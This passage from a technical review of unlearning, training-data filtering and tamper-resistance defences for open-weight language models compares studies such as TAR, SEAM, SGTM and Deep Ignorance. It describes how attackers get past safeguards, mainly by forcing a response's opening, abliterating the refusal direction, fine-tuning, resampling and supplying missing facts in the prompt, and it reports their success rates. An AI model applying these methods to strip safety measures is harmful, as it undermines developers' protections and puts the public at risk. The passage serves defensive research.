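If the unlearned model's weights still contain the hidden knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model's behaviour and discard the weights. Lee and colleagues do this by distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce the unlearned model's next-token distributions.

They first tested the best case for ordinary unlearning. They trained the model that knew English and Korean to imitate a model trained only on English, until the divergence between their outputs on English and Korean text was close to zero. They then fine-tuned the imitator and the English-only model on Korean. The imitator learned Korean much faster, so its weights still held something useful for the language. A model that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.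 Experiments with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division, showed the same pattern.

In reality, a developer has no such teacher and has to use an unlearned model. Training a student from scratch is also expensive, so Lee and colleagues propose a cheaper version called UNDO:

1. Unlearn the model with a standard method such as MaxEnt. This is the teacher.
2. Make a copy and damage its weights θ by replacing them with (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is random noise. With α = 0 the copy is intact, and with α = β = 1 it is a fresh network.
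3. Train the damaged copy to match the teacher's output distributions on unlabelled text, until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to be retained.

Damaging the model more removes more of the hidden knowledge but requires more repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining used. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Lee and colleagues measured robustness by fine-tuning each model on the forgotten material for 500 steps and taking the most successful of ten learning rates.

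The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, a more realistic model. UNDO slowed the return of WMDP knowledge, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the cause was too little repair, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training did.

Distillation is relevant to sampling control because the student learns only from the teacher's probabilities after many prefixes, which is the same kind of information the attacker sees. If the student learns almost no Korean, the teacher's outputs on those prefixes can't have contained much usable Korean.

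For the same reason, distillation won't fix a leak that already appears in the teacher's outputs. If the teacher still names the butler one time in three when asked who did it, and the distillation text includes that question, a faithful student will name him just as often. The student should do better on prefixes outside the distillation text, such as an unusual keyword prompt, because the teacher's old weights might still produce the answer there, but the student never learned it. Lee and colleagues tested their models only by fine-tuning, so nobody has yet measured this benefit under sampling attacks.

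### What an evaluation would have to measure

On present evidence, unlearning can make a model give an answer less often when prompted with the wordings the developer tested. This is a per-sample guarantee, which an attacker can defeat by resampling or changing the prefix. A reference guarantee is possible in principle, but no study here establishes one for a method that leaves the model useful.

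To support a reference guarantee, an evaluator would have to compute the bits measure from the voucher example for each forgotten answer s and each prefix:

log2(p_unlearned(s | prefix) / p_reference(s | prefix))

A positive value is the number of bits that the unlearned model still contributes towards the answer, and a strongly negative value means that the answer is so improbable that it stands out. Positive and negative values would cancel out in an average, so an evaluator should report the extremes. The prefixes should include reworded and indirect questions, keyword prompts and partly written answers, since each has exposed knowledge that a direct question did not.

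An evaluator with the weights can compute the exact probability of any one wording by multiplying its next-token probabilities, even if that probability is one in a trillion. Sampling is still useful for finding other wordings of the same fact.

The hardest part of testing unlearning is getting a reference model that never saw the removed data, because few developers will retrain a large model just for a test. They could instead plant random codes in the training data before pretraining and unlearn them afterwards. A model that never saw a code can only guess it, so the baseline is known without retraining, as with the voucher code. The codes are also independent of one another, so the same set would work for Deeb and Roger's test.

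A method that fails a test on planted codes has clearly not removed them, but passing would be weaker evidence that it can remove dangerous knowledge. A planted code appears in a few places and has no connection to anything else, while a laboratory technique overlaps with much of the biology that the developer wants the model to keep.

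## Never teaching the knowledge

Unlearning means finding and erasing what a model has learned about a subject, and much of it usually survives. A developer can avoid that problem by leaving the material out of the training data. If the weights never held a fact, an attacker can't get it from them by forcing the opening of a response or drawing more samples. This makes leaving material out the strongest candidate for a defence against an attacker who controls sampling. But a model can work out some facts that nobody taught it, and an attacker can put others in the prompt.

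### What absence guarantees

Let S be the secret, R the training data left after filtering, and θ the weights. Training computes θ from R and some random numbers. The sampler then computes every output from θ, the attacker's prefix and more random numbers. If the attacker starts out knowing nothing about S, these steps can lose information about it but can't add any, so

I(S; output) ≤ I(S; θ) ≤ I(S; R)

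where I is the mutual information that Deeb and Roger used to define successful unlearning. The shop generated the voucher code at random, so once a filter has caught every copy, the rest of the data says nothing about it and the right-hand side is zero. The attacker then has all 40 bits left to search. The inequality even covers someone who edits the weights, provided the edit brings in no information about S.

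A filtered model is also its own retrained reference. It therefore meets the reference guarantee exactly for the documents that the developer removed.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) treats the harmful documents as a random draw, independent of the safe ones. It points out that a model trained without that draw holds no information about it, but may still have learned enough from the safe documents to do the harmful task.

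Suppose a developer removes the last chapter of the detective story and trains on the rest. There are two equally likely suspects, so the culprit's name carries one bit of information. If the clues in the earlier chapters point to the right suspect 90% of the time, they carry 0.53 bits, and a good enough model could learn all of that without seeing the ending. Facts about biology or chemistry are more like the culprit's name than the voucher code, because they follow in part from other facts. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much a filter protects them.

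### How much a filter removes

The largest public experiment comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens with more science and more questions and answers. The models differed in how much text on sensitive biology they saw. The filter works in three steps:

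1. A large language model extracts technical terms from 15,231 papers on the sensitive topics. After further checks, 6,178 terms remain.
2. A text search flags every document that contains at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the web documents.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the flagged documents and lets the harmless ones back in.

The "strong" filter skips the third step and deletes everything flagged. The "weak" filter uses the classifier only on the final 50 billion tokens, where it cuts the share of deleted documents from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running all three steps on all the data would add 0.83% to the training computation.

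On a labelled test set, the term search caught 98% of the sensitive documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues accepted many false alarms to keep the misses low.

They measured the result with the biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on those questions, so they used two versions of the test that are harder to game. One leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other, a cloze test, presents each answer separately and compares the probabilities the model gives them, so the model never sees the four options together. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

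| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models' cloze scores fell to about chance, but on multiple choice they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from knowledge of ordinary biology, which lets a model rule out implausible options. The filtered models would still be of some use to an attacker who already had a short list of candidates, as a weak check, because they could rank the candidates better than chance.

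These scores are directly relevant to sampling control because the models had no refusal training, so a forced opening would have had no refusal to bypass. O'Brien and colleagues also tried two attacks that change only the prompt. When they put 16 worked examples before each question, the filtered models revealed less than the unfiltered one but more than models with circuit breakers, the defence that disrupts activations on harmful content. Against optimised attack strings, the filtered models did better on average than the models with circuit breakers.

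The models were weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test, so filtering had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading model.

### Attacks on the filtered model's activations and weights

Tampering with a model can also test for hidden knowledge. In one attack, O'Brien and colleagues optimised a change to the activations at five layers until the model answered 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same change while it answered the test questions. The attack worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test but failed on the cloze test. They suspect that it taught the model how to answer multiple-choice questions in general. That seems right, since 32 questions can't contain the answers to hundreds of others, and uncovering hidden facts should have raised the cloze scores too.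 Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models made them more resistant to both this attack and the worked examples.

The fine-tuning attack made two passes through 24,453 papers on the sensitive topics, about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one on the biology questions afterwards, whereas earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contained none of the missing biology, quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not change the filtered models' scores. This is what one would expect if circuit breakers hide knowledge the model already has, while filtering prevents the model from learning it.

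O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and that anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover only a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge.

Rosati and colleagues use the same models to dispute what the slow relearning shows. A transformer's attention heads compare query vectors with key vectors, and only the product of the two affects the output. Multiplying the query weights by a number α and dividing the key weights by α therefore leaves every output unchanged, but it changes how the model learns. Measured in terms of the original weights, each step of gradient descent now moves the query weights 1/α² times as much as before and the key weights α² times as much. With α = 8, the query weights move 1/64 as much and the key weights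 64 times as much.

They rescaled the models and then fine-tuned them on biology questions for 293 steps:

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, α = 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, α = 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

A pass over the weights that took little compute made the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. Another pass made the unfiltered model look as resistant to tampering as a filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that, after accounting for these effects, filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering.

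That claim goes further than the table supports. The table compares a filtered model that has a helpful scaling with an unfiltered model that lacks one, and the filtered model still trails by six points on the questions it hadn't trained on, although the gap is uncertain with three runs each. A 293-step attack is also weak evidence about a 10,000-step one. But the result does show that slow relearning is poor evidence that the knowledge is absent, since a developer can produce slow relearning without removing anything.

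None of this matters to an attacker who controls only sampling, because rescaling leaves the next-token distribution the same after every prefix. For that attacker, the cloze scores are therefore better evidence than any relearning curve.

### When the filter misses something

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, but a sensitive passage may sit in the middle of an otherwise harmless page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 learned some French from its English training pages because some of them quoted a French sentence or two.

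They therefore label individual tokens. One version lets the model read the sensitive tokens but never trains it to predict them. The other also replaces each sensitive token with a blank marker. They use medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and try to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology. They train models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

They measured the effect by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. It would need about one 7,000th of the computation used for the largest model with blanked tokens, and about one 30th of that used for the largest model with whole documents removed. Both gaps widened as the models grew, which is encouraging because larger models might have learned more from the medical text a filter misses. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two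 medical exams, and with token filtering their free-form answers to health questions were correct a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

Rathi and Radford also looked at whether a model that knows little about a subject is worse at refusing questions about it, since it may need to recognise the subject to refuse. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model, so a developer can combine filtering with refusal training.

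Token labels can be wrong too. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, propose a method that tolerates mistakes, called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Instead of deleting the sensitive text, they train on it, but steer what the model learns into a small set of parameters and delete those before release. In each layer they reserve one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 hidden units. The treatment of a text depends on its label:

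| Label | How the model reads the text | Parameters that the update changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Normally | Only the reserved ones |
| Harmless | With the reserved parameters set to zero | Only the others |
| None, or uncertain | Normally | All |

The developer uses the harmless texts to train the rest of the network to work without the reserved parameters. After training, the developer permanently sets those parameters to zero.

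Suppose the reserved units have learned from labelled passages to predict *butler* wherever the novel's ending comes up. A passage that the classifier missed will tend to activate the same units, and more of what the model learns from it will end up in them. To check this, Shilov and colleagues measured updates relative to parameter size and found that unlabelled sensitive text mostly changed the reserved parameters. But the remaining parameters received updates of similar size from both kinds of text, so update size can't be the whole explanation.

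A test of wrong labels used a model of 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. The finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

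In a larger test, Shilov and colleagues tried to keep biology out of 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter deleted the biology articles, and a strict one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on all the articles.

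| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM matched the strict filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects. It needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. Relearning speed is open to Rosati and colleagues' objection here too, though a sevenfold gap over RMU is large. SGTM also left the model slightly weaker overall, which may have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with a weakly filtered one, which they stopped training early so that the two were equally good at other subjects. The relearning curves came together in the later stages.

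SGTM doesn't strictly keep the knowledge out of the model, because the network reads the sensitive text during training. Whatever leaks into the other parameters stays in the released weights, and a well-chosen prefix might elicit it. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, so nobody knows yet what repeated sampling would recover.

### Facts the model can work out

A filter that removes every document stating a fact can still leave clues to it in the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied whether a language model can infer a fact that no training document states. They gave five real cities invented names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on noisy distances and directions between these and known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single document revealed which city an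 invented name stood for.

The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris, name its country, and answer questions about its food, though not reliably. The prompt included none of the distances and the model wrote out no reasoning, so it had inferred the city's identity during training. In other tasks, models trained only on the results of coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased, and models trained on inputs and outputs of an unknown function could sometimes write its definition.

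Filtering the training data for sentences that identify the city would have removed nothing. The ability also seems to increase with model size, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both.

However, the tasks were chosen to bring out this ability. Each hidden city had about 5,000 training examples, all in the same narrow format and all pointing to one simple fact. Clues to a laboratory method would be sparser and spread across many kinds of document, and the model would have to combine them into something much more complicated than a city's name. Even on these tasks the models often failed, particularly the smaller ones on complex structures. The experiments prove that a filter can leave a fact recoverable, but they don't measure how often that happens with dangerous knowledge.

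Both models are also long out of date. A current model can reason at length before it answers, and an attacker who controls sampling can let it reason for as long as they like, resample each step, and keep the promising ones. The attacker can use this to try to derive the missing fact from what the model has learned. The inequality still holds, because the derivation can't yield more information about S than R contains, but when S is a scientific fact, R may contain nearly all of that information. In that case, only the difficulty of the derivation protects the fact, and that difficulty falls as models improve.

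### Facts the attacker supplies

An attacker can also type the missing knowledge into the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that this undermines any attempt to make a model safe by removing knowledge, including training it from scratch without the data.

Shumailov and colleagues divide knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, which combine them. In their example, something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, and a cat that is big and striped is a tiger. A zebra is also big and striped, and it gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, "big" and "striped" have to stay, or the model would lose zebras as well. An attacker can therefore define a tiger in the prompt, under any name, and the model will reason about tigers as well as it did before. They call this ununlearning, and conclude that developers will always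 need to filter what goes into a model and what comes out, which they can't do once the weights are public.

*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, but *Deep Ignorance* reports a relevant one. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers on sensitive biology. The filtered models did badly without the abstract, but with it in the prompt they did well, much like the unfiltered model. Models that also had circuit breakers did badly even with the abstract, because circuit breakers react to the subject wherever the text comes from.

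This is the clearest gain from combining the two defences, but also the combination's weakest point. No model in the study withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract. Adaptive attacks that change only the prompt, described in an earlier section, have also defeated circuit breakers.

An attacker can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, but how much this matters depends on what the model adds to it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for a document could read it without the model's help. This applies to their own questions, because they asked for ones that a layperson could easily answer with the abstract.

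The tiger example is a harder case, in which the attacker supplies a definition and the model works out what follows from it. Similarly, a model that has never seen a paper could explain it to someone who has it but doesn't understand it, fill in the steps it leaves out, or find the mistake in an attempt to follow it. A reference guarantee doesn't limit this kind of help, and no test here measures it. Measuring it would require comparing how far people get with the paper alone and with both the paper and a filtered model.

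### A skill that overlaps with ordinary programming

The experiments so far concern factual knowledge. In October 2026, Moonshot tried to withhold a skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly three trillion parameters, far more than any model discussed above. An attacker can get past its refusals with one forced opening, so the model's abilities matter more than its refusals.

Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at breaking into software during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

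Moonshot then did what developers rarely do, and published the score of a version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to gain the ability to run any code it likes. Constantin gives the results for all four models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
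|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new training raised the score by 57 points over K3 with the security data included, and by nearly 48 points with it removed. Removing the data therefore prevented about a sixth of the improvement.

Part of the reason may be that the cuts came late. The Kimi announcement describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so whatever K3 had already learned about security was still in the weights when the filtered training began. Rosati and colleagues use a toy model to show why later training wouldn't remove it. The model's single parameter starts at zero, takes one step towards a secret label of +1 or −1, and then takes many steps back towards zero. With a step size of 0.1, a hundred later steps shrink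 the parameter to about 0.000003, too small to notice in the model's behaviour, but its sign still reveals the label.

Late cuts can't explain most of the result, though. K3 solved only a third of the tasks, and most of the rise happened during the training that Moonshot had filtered. The filter may have missed a lot, but Moonshot hasn't published enough to judge that. More likely, breaking into software consists largely of skills that programmers need anyway, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out how a program uses memory, and trying things until one works. Moonshot could remove lessons on attacking software, but it had to keep these skills to sell a coding model.

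The test also supplies the facts about each flaw, through the code and the hint. Because the flaws are recent, the training data is unlikely to have covered many of them anyway. A filter that keeps facts out of the training data can therefore do little here.

Earlier work by other groups found that filtering toxic text out of the training data did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and fails for tendencies such as rudeness, which need no precise knowledge. Exploiting software seems to fall between these, because it needs knowledge, but that knowledge is spread over a large share of the code and technical writing that a developer wants the model to learn.

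Repeated sampling further weakens the remaining protection. Maier notes that the test allows three attempts per task. If every task had the same chance of success on each attempt, the released model's score of 81% would imply a 42.5% chance per attempt, and two more attempts would raise its score to 94%, above that of the version without the cuts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the model may be unable to solve some of them however often it tries. But an attacker can check each exploit by running it, so extra attempts take only computing time.

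Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it doesn't claim to have made the model harmless. The cuts made a difference by that standard, since the full version would have beaten DeepSeek's model on this test and the released one does not. An attacker who wants the strongest open-weight model for the job gains nothing from K3.1 Pro, but only because DeepSeek has already released a better one.

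## When the attacker can also change the weights

Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro to control its sampling can also retrain it. Most people with full sampling control have the weights, so a defence that works only if the weights stay unchanged gives little protection. Fine-tuning experiments can also reveal knowledge that is still in the weights, which an attacker who can only sample might elicit with some prefix.

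### Fine-tuning as a test of what a model still knows

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared prompt attacks with tampering on the same 65 models. They used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B, saved eight versions of the model per method, and added one published by other researchers. Five of their attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed activations or weights.

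The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the best version from each of four methods. Guessing scores 25%. The last column gives a rating out of 10 for the model's conversation before any attack. TAR, described below, is a defence against fine-tuning.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
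| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Sixteen steps of fine-tuning on at most 128 examples undid the effects of every method that had left the model useful. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Some of the examples were biology papers, but so little training is unlikely to have taught the model most of the subject.

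Fine-tuning also gave a conservative estimate of what prompts could extract. The better of two types of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also matched or beat another prompt attack on 60 models, which the UK AI Security Institute contributed and kept secret from most of the team. A developer who fine-tunes a model and recovers nothing therefore has some reason to expect that prompts will also fail. But none of the prompt attacks fixed the first words of the model's answer or sampled many answers, and all the models were versions of Llama 3 8B.

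### Why neither kind of robustness implies the other

Circuit breakers withstood the prompt attacks in this test but failed against fine-tuning. The reverse can also happen, because researchers who call a model tamper-resistant usually mean only that it resists fine-tuning, and someone who holds the weights can leave them unchanged and just sample. Rosati and colleagues' rescaling trick, for example, made a model harder to fine-tune but would not hinder a sampling attack at all.

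*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to make a released model resist fine-tuning while keeping it as capable as an ordinary one. The developer trains only 70% of a new model's parameters, leaves the rest at their random starting values, and keeps secret which are which. Anyone who later fine-tunes the whole model also changes the untrained parameters. On one language test, a model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 64% after full fine-tuning, compared with 79% for one trained in the usual way. Because the released model is meant to stay capable, the method does nothing to stop an attacker who only samples from it.

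### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, make fine-tuning attacks part of the training. Their method, TAR, works as follows:

1. Apply an ordinary safeguard, such as one that scrambles the activations on hazardous text.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Work out which change to the copy's weights would make the attack less successful, and apply that change to the original.
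4. Adjust the original to preserve its performance on harmless text, and return to step 2.

Write θ for the original's weights and A(θ) for the weights after an attack A. TAR looks for the θ that minimises

λ_TR · E_A[L_TR(A(θ))] + λ_ret · L_ret(θ)

The first term averages over simulated attacks and is small when they fail. The second is the usual prediction loss on harmless text, plus the squared distance between the model's current activations on that text and its activations after step 1. For biology, the weights λ_TR and λ_ret were 4 and 1, and training ran for 750 rounds.

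In step 3, TAR treats the attack as if it added a fixed amount to the weights, because calculating exactly how a change to the original would affect the copy 64 steps later would take a great deal of computation.

Tamirisa and colleagues got the best results with an L_TR that makes the attacked copy's predictions as uncertain as possible. In the detective example, the copy should still give the two suspects even odds after 64 steps of training on the last chapter. They also tried the more obvious choice, which is to make the hazardous text as improbable as possible for the copy. The model then learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attack quickly recovered.

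Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Afterwards, its average accuracy on hazardous biology was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for the undefended model. TAR also reduced accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. A version of TAR for refusals helped much less. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues say they designed TAR to resist only fine-tuning, not jailbreaks.

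### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, let the attacker train the model but try to make the result useless. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. Their method, SEAM, minimises

L = L_ul + α · L_up + β · (g_a·g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

The last term is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. L_ul makes the harmful answers less likely, so that an attacker needs more steps, and L_up trains the model to refuse. The constants α and β are 1 and 0.01.

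For example, suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is g_a = (3, 4) for the harmful loss and g_b = (−4, −3) for the ordinary loss. Their cosine is −0.96, so they point in nearly opposite directions. If an attacker takes a step of −0.01 · g_a, the harmful loss falls by about 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 and the ordinary loss rises by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24. The model gets worse at ordinary tasks almost as fast as it gets better at giving harmful answers.

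Minimising the cosine directly would require second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model. SEAM estimates them by comparing gradients at two slightly different settings of the weights.

In one test on Llama 2 7B, Wang, Zhu and Wang trained the defence on seven categories of harm and attacked it with the remaining categories. At the lowest learning rate, the attack raised the harmfulness score to 11.7%, compared with 27.1% for the undefended model. At the highest learning rate, the defended model's harmfulness score was zero, but its average score on general tests fell from 50.9% to 26.6%. The undefended model reached 77.5% harmfulness in the same attack and kept nearly all its general ability.

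Gradient descent triggers this trap, so an attacker who only samples never sets it off. Against that attacker, SEAM's only protections are its extra refusal training and the lower probability of the harmful answers it trained on.

### Attacks that need no training

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests TAR and SEAM with two attacks that involve no fine-tuning. One forces every response to begin with the same agreement to help. The other, abliteration, removes the refusal direction from the weights. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench.

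| Defence | No attack | Forced opening | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |

Kuo and colleagues gave the two attacks unequal numbers of attempts. They tried one opening per request but 96 different edits of the weights, and counted a success if any edit worked. Against SEAM, a single edit chosen at random succeeded on only 4% of requests, but a single edit chosen by its results on other requests succeeded on 84%. An attacker therefore needs to find only one good edit.

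TAR held up better, but it is hard to say by how much because Kuo and colleagues report differing figures for what seems to be the same attack. They also report 68% on AdvBench, and both 33% and 77% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. TAR had reduced the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, so some of the model's apparent safety may just be lost ability.

Kuo and colleagues propose their own defence, ART, which abliterates the model during training and makes the edited copy worse at producing harmful answers. On a third set of requests, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning's at about 77%. TAR reduced fine-tuning's success rate to 50% but abliteration's only to 83%. Each defence helped most against the attack simulated during its training, and combining them gave success rates of 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for abliteration.

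### Why one forced opening achieved so little

The 10% success rate against ordinary refusal training is far below the near-total success that Struppek and colleagues reported, probably mostly because the two studies used different numbers and kinds of openings. Struppek and colleagues' highest figures count a request as a success if any of 115 openings worked. Their generic agreement, the kind of opening closest to Kuo and colleagues', succeeded on only about 20% of requests on average. Kuo and colleagues' figures for the ordinary 8B model are similar, between 10% and 20% depending on the benchmark.

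The choice of model matters less. Struppek and colleagues' tests of the Llama 3 family show that Llama models aren't generally immune to forced openings. Size made some difference in Kuo and colleagues' tests, where the opening raised the success rate from 16% to 37% on a 3B model but only from 13% to 20% on the 8B model.

The judges differed too. Kuo and colleagues used a single classifier, which read the request and the answer and returned yes or no. Struppek and colleagues counted an answer only if two judges agreed, so lenient scoring is unlikely to explain their higher rates.

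We can't calculate what 115 attempts per request would achieve against TAR from the results of one attempt, because the result depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. The 13% is a lower limit on what an attacker with full sampling control could achieve.

### Why resistance to fine-tuning erodes

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests of two such defences, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise, and its original test presented the attacker's training data in the same order every time. Shuffling the data and trying a few random seeds made both defences fail in some runs. Small changes to the training program, the learning-rate schedule or the format of the test questions could also reverse the result.

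An attacker can run the attack several times with different random seeds and keep the best model, just as they can draw repeated samples and keep the best one. The TAR paper originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but its current version claims hundreds.

#### Training for longer

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens if the attacker keeps training. They reviewed 15 defences and concluded that each relies on limited assumptions about the attacker. Some protect the model only while its weights stay close to the released ones. TAR trains against a simulated attack of fixed length. SEAM makes two gradients oppose each other at the released weights, but gradients change as the weights move. The developer must choose a defence before release, and the attacker can then choose how long to train.

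They then attacked six of the defences, not including TAR or SEAM, on four models at three learning rates. Each of the 72 runs made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. Every model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest increase was only 0.022. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

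The clearest exception was a defence called VAA, which kept the harmfulness of Zephyr 7B below 0.07 throughout. Before the attack, the defended model scored 42.5% on general tests, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. In some other runs, harmfulness rose but general ability fell sharply, which would leave the attacker with a poor model.

#### Protecting the layers where refusal happens

A developer might also try to find and protect the part of the model that produces refusals. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested this idea on six models. They fine-tuned each on 100 harmful examples, which removed its refusals, and then replaced the activations at one layer with those of the original model. On Llama 3.1 8B, doing this at about layer 15 restored refusal, which suggested protecting the layers up to that point.

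When the attack was repeated with layers 0 to 17 frozen, so that training couldn't change them, refusal still fell from above 90% to at most 1%. The damage had moved to later layers, and restoring refusal now required replacing activations at layer 27 or 28. Freezing worked against five or ten harmful examples but failed with 25. It could therefore help a company that fine-tunes models for customers whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but an attacker who holds the weights can unfreeze the layers.

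Another defence removed the two strongest components of the weight change after an attack. This restored refusal on four models, until the attacker spread the change over more components. From these failures, the paper derives five checks for any defence that protects a particular part of a model:

- Tell the attacker how the defence works. Both defences fell to zero refusal against attackers who knew about them.
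- Report results for a range of attack strengths, since a defence may hold against five examples and fail against a hundred.
- Test harmless requests too. One repair brought refusal of harmful requests to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of harmless ones.
- Compare the defence with an untargeted change of the same size. Against attackers who knew the defence, shrinking the whole weight change worked as well as a repair aimed at safety.
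- Give the defender a way to notice failure. A detector built for this purpose flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

The first three checks apply equally to defences against sampling attacks. For example, a test of forced openings should vary their length and let the attacker choose them with knowledge of the defence.

### Judging a model by what it can do without safeguards

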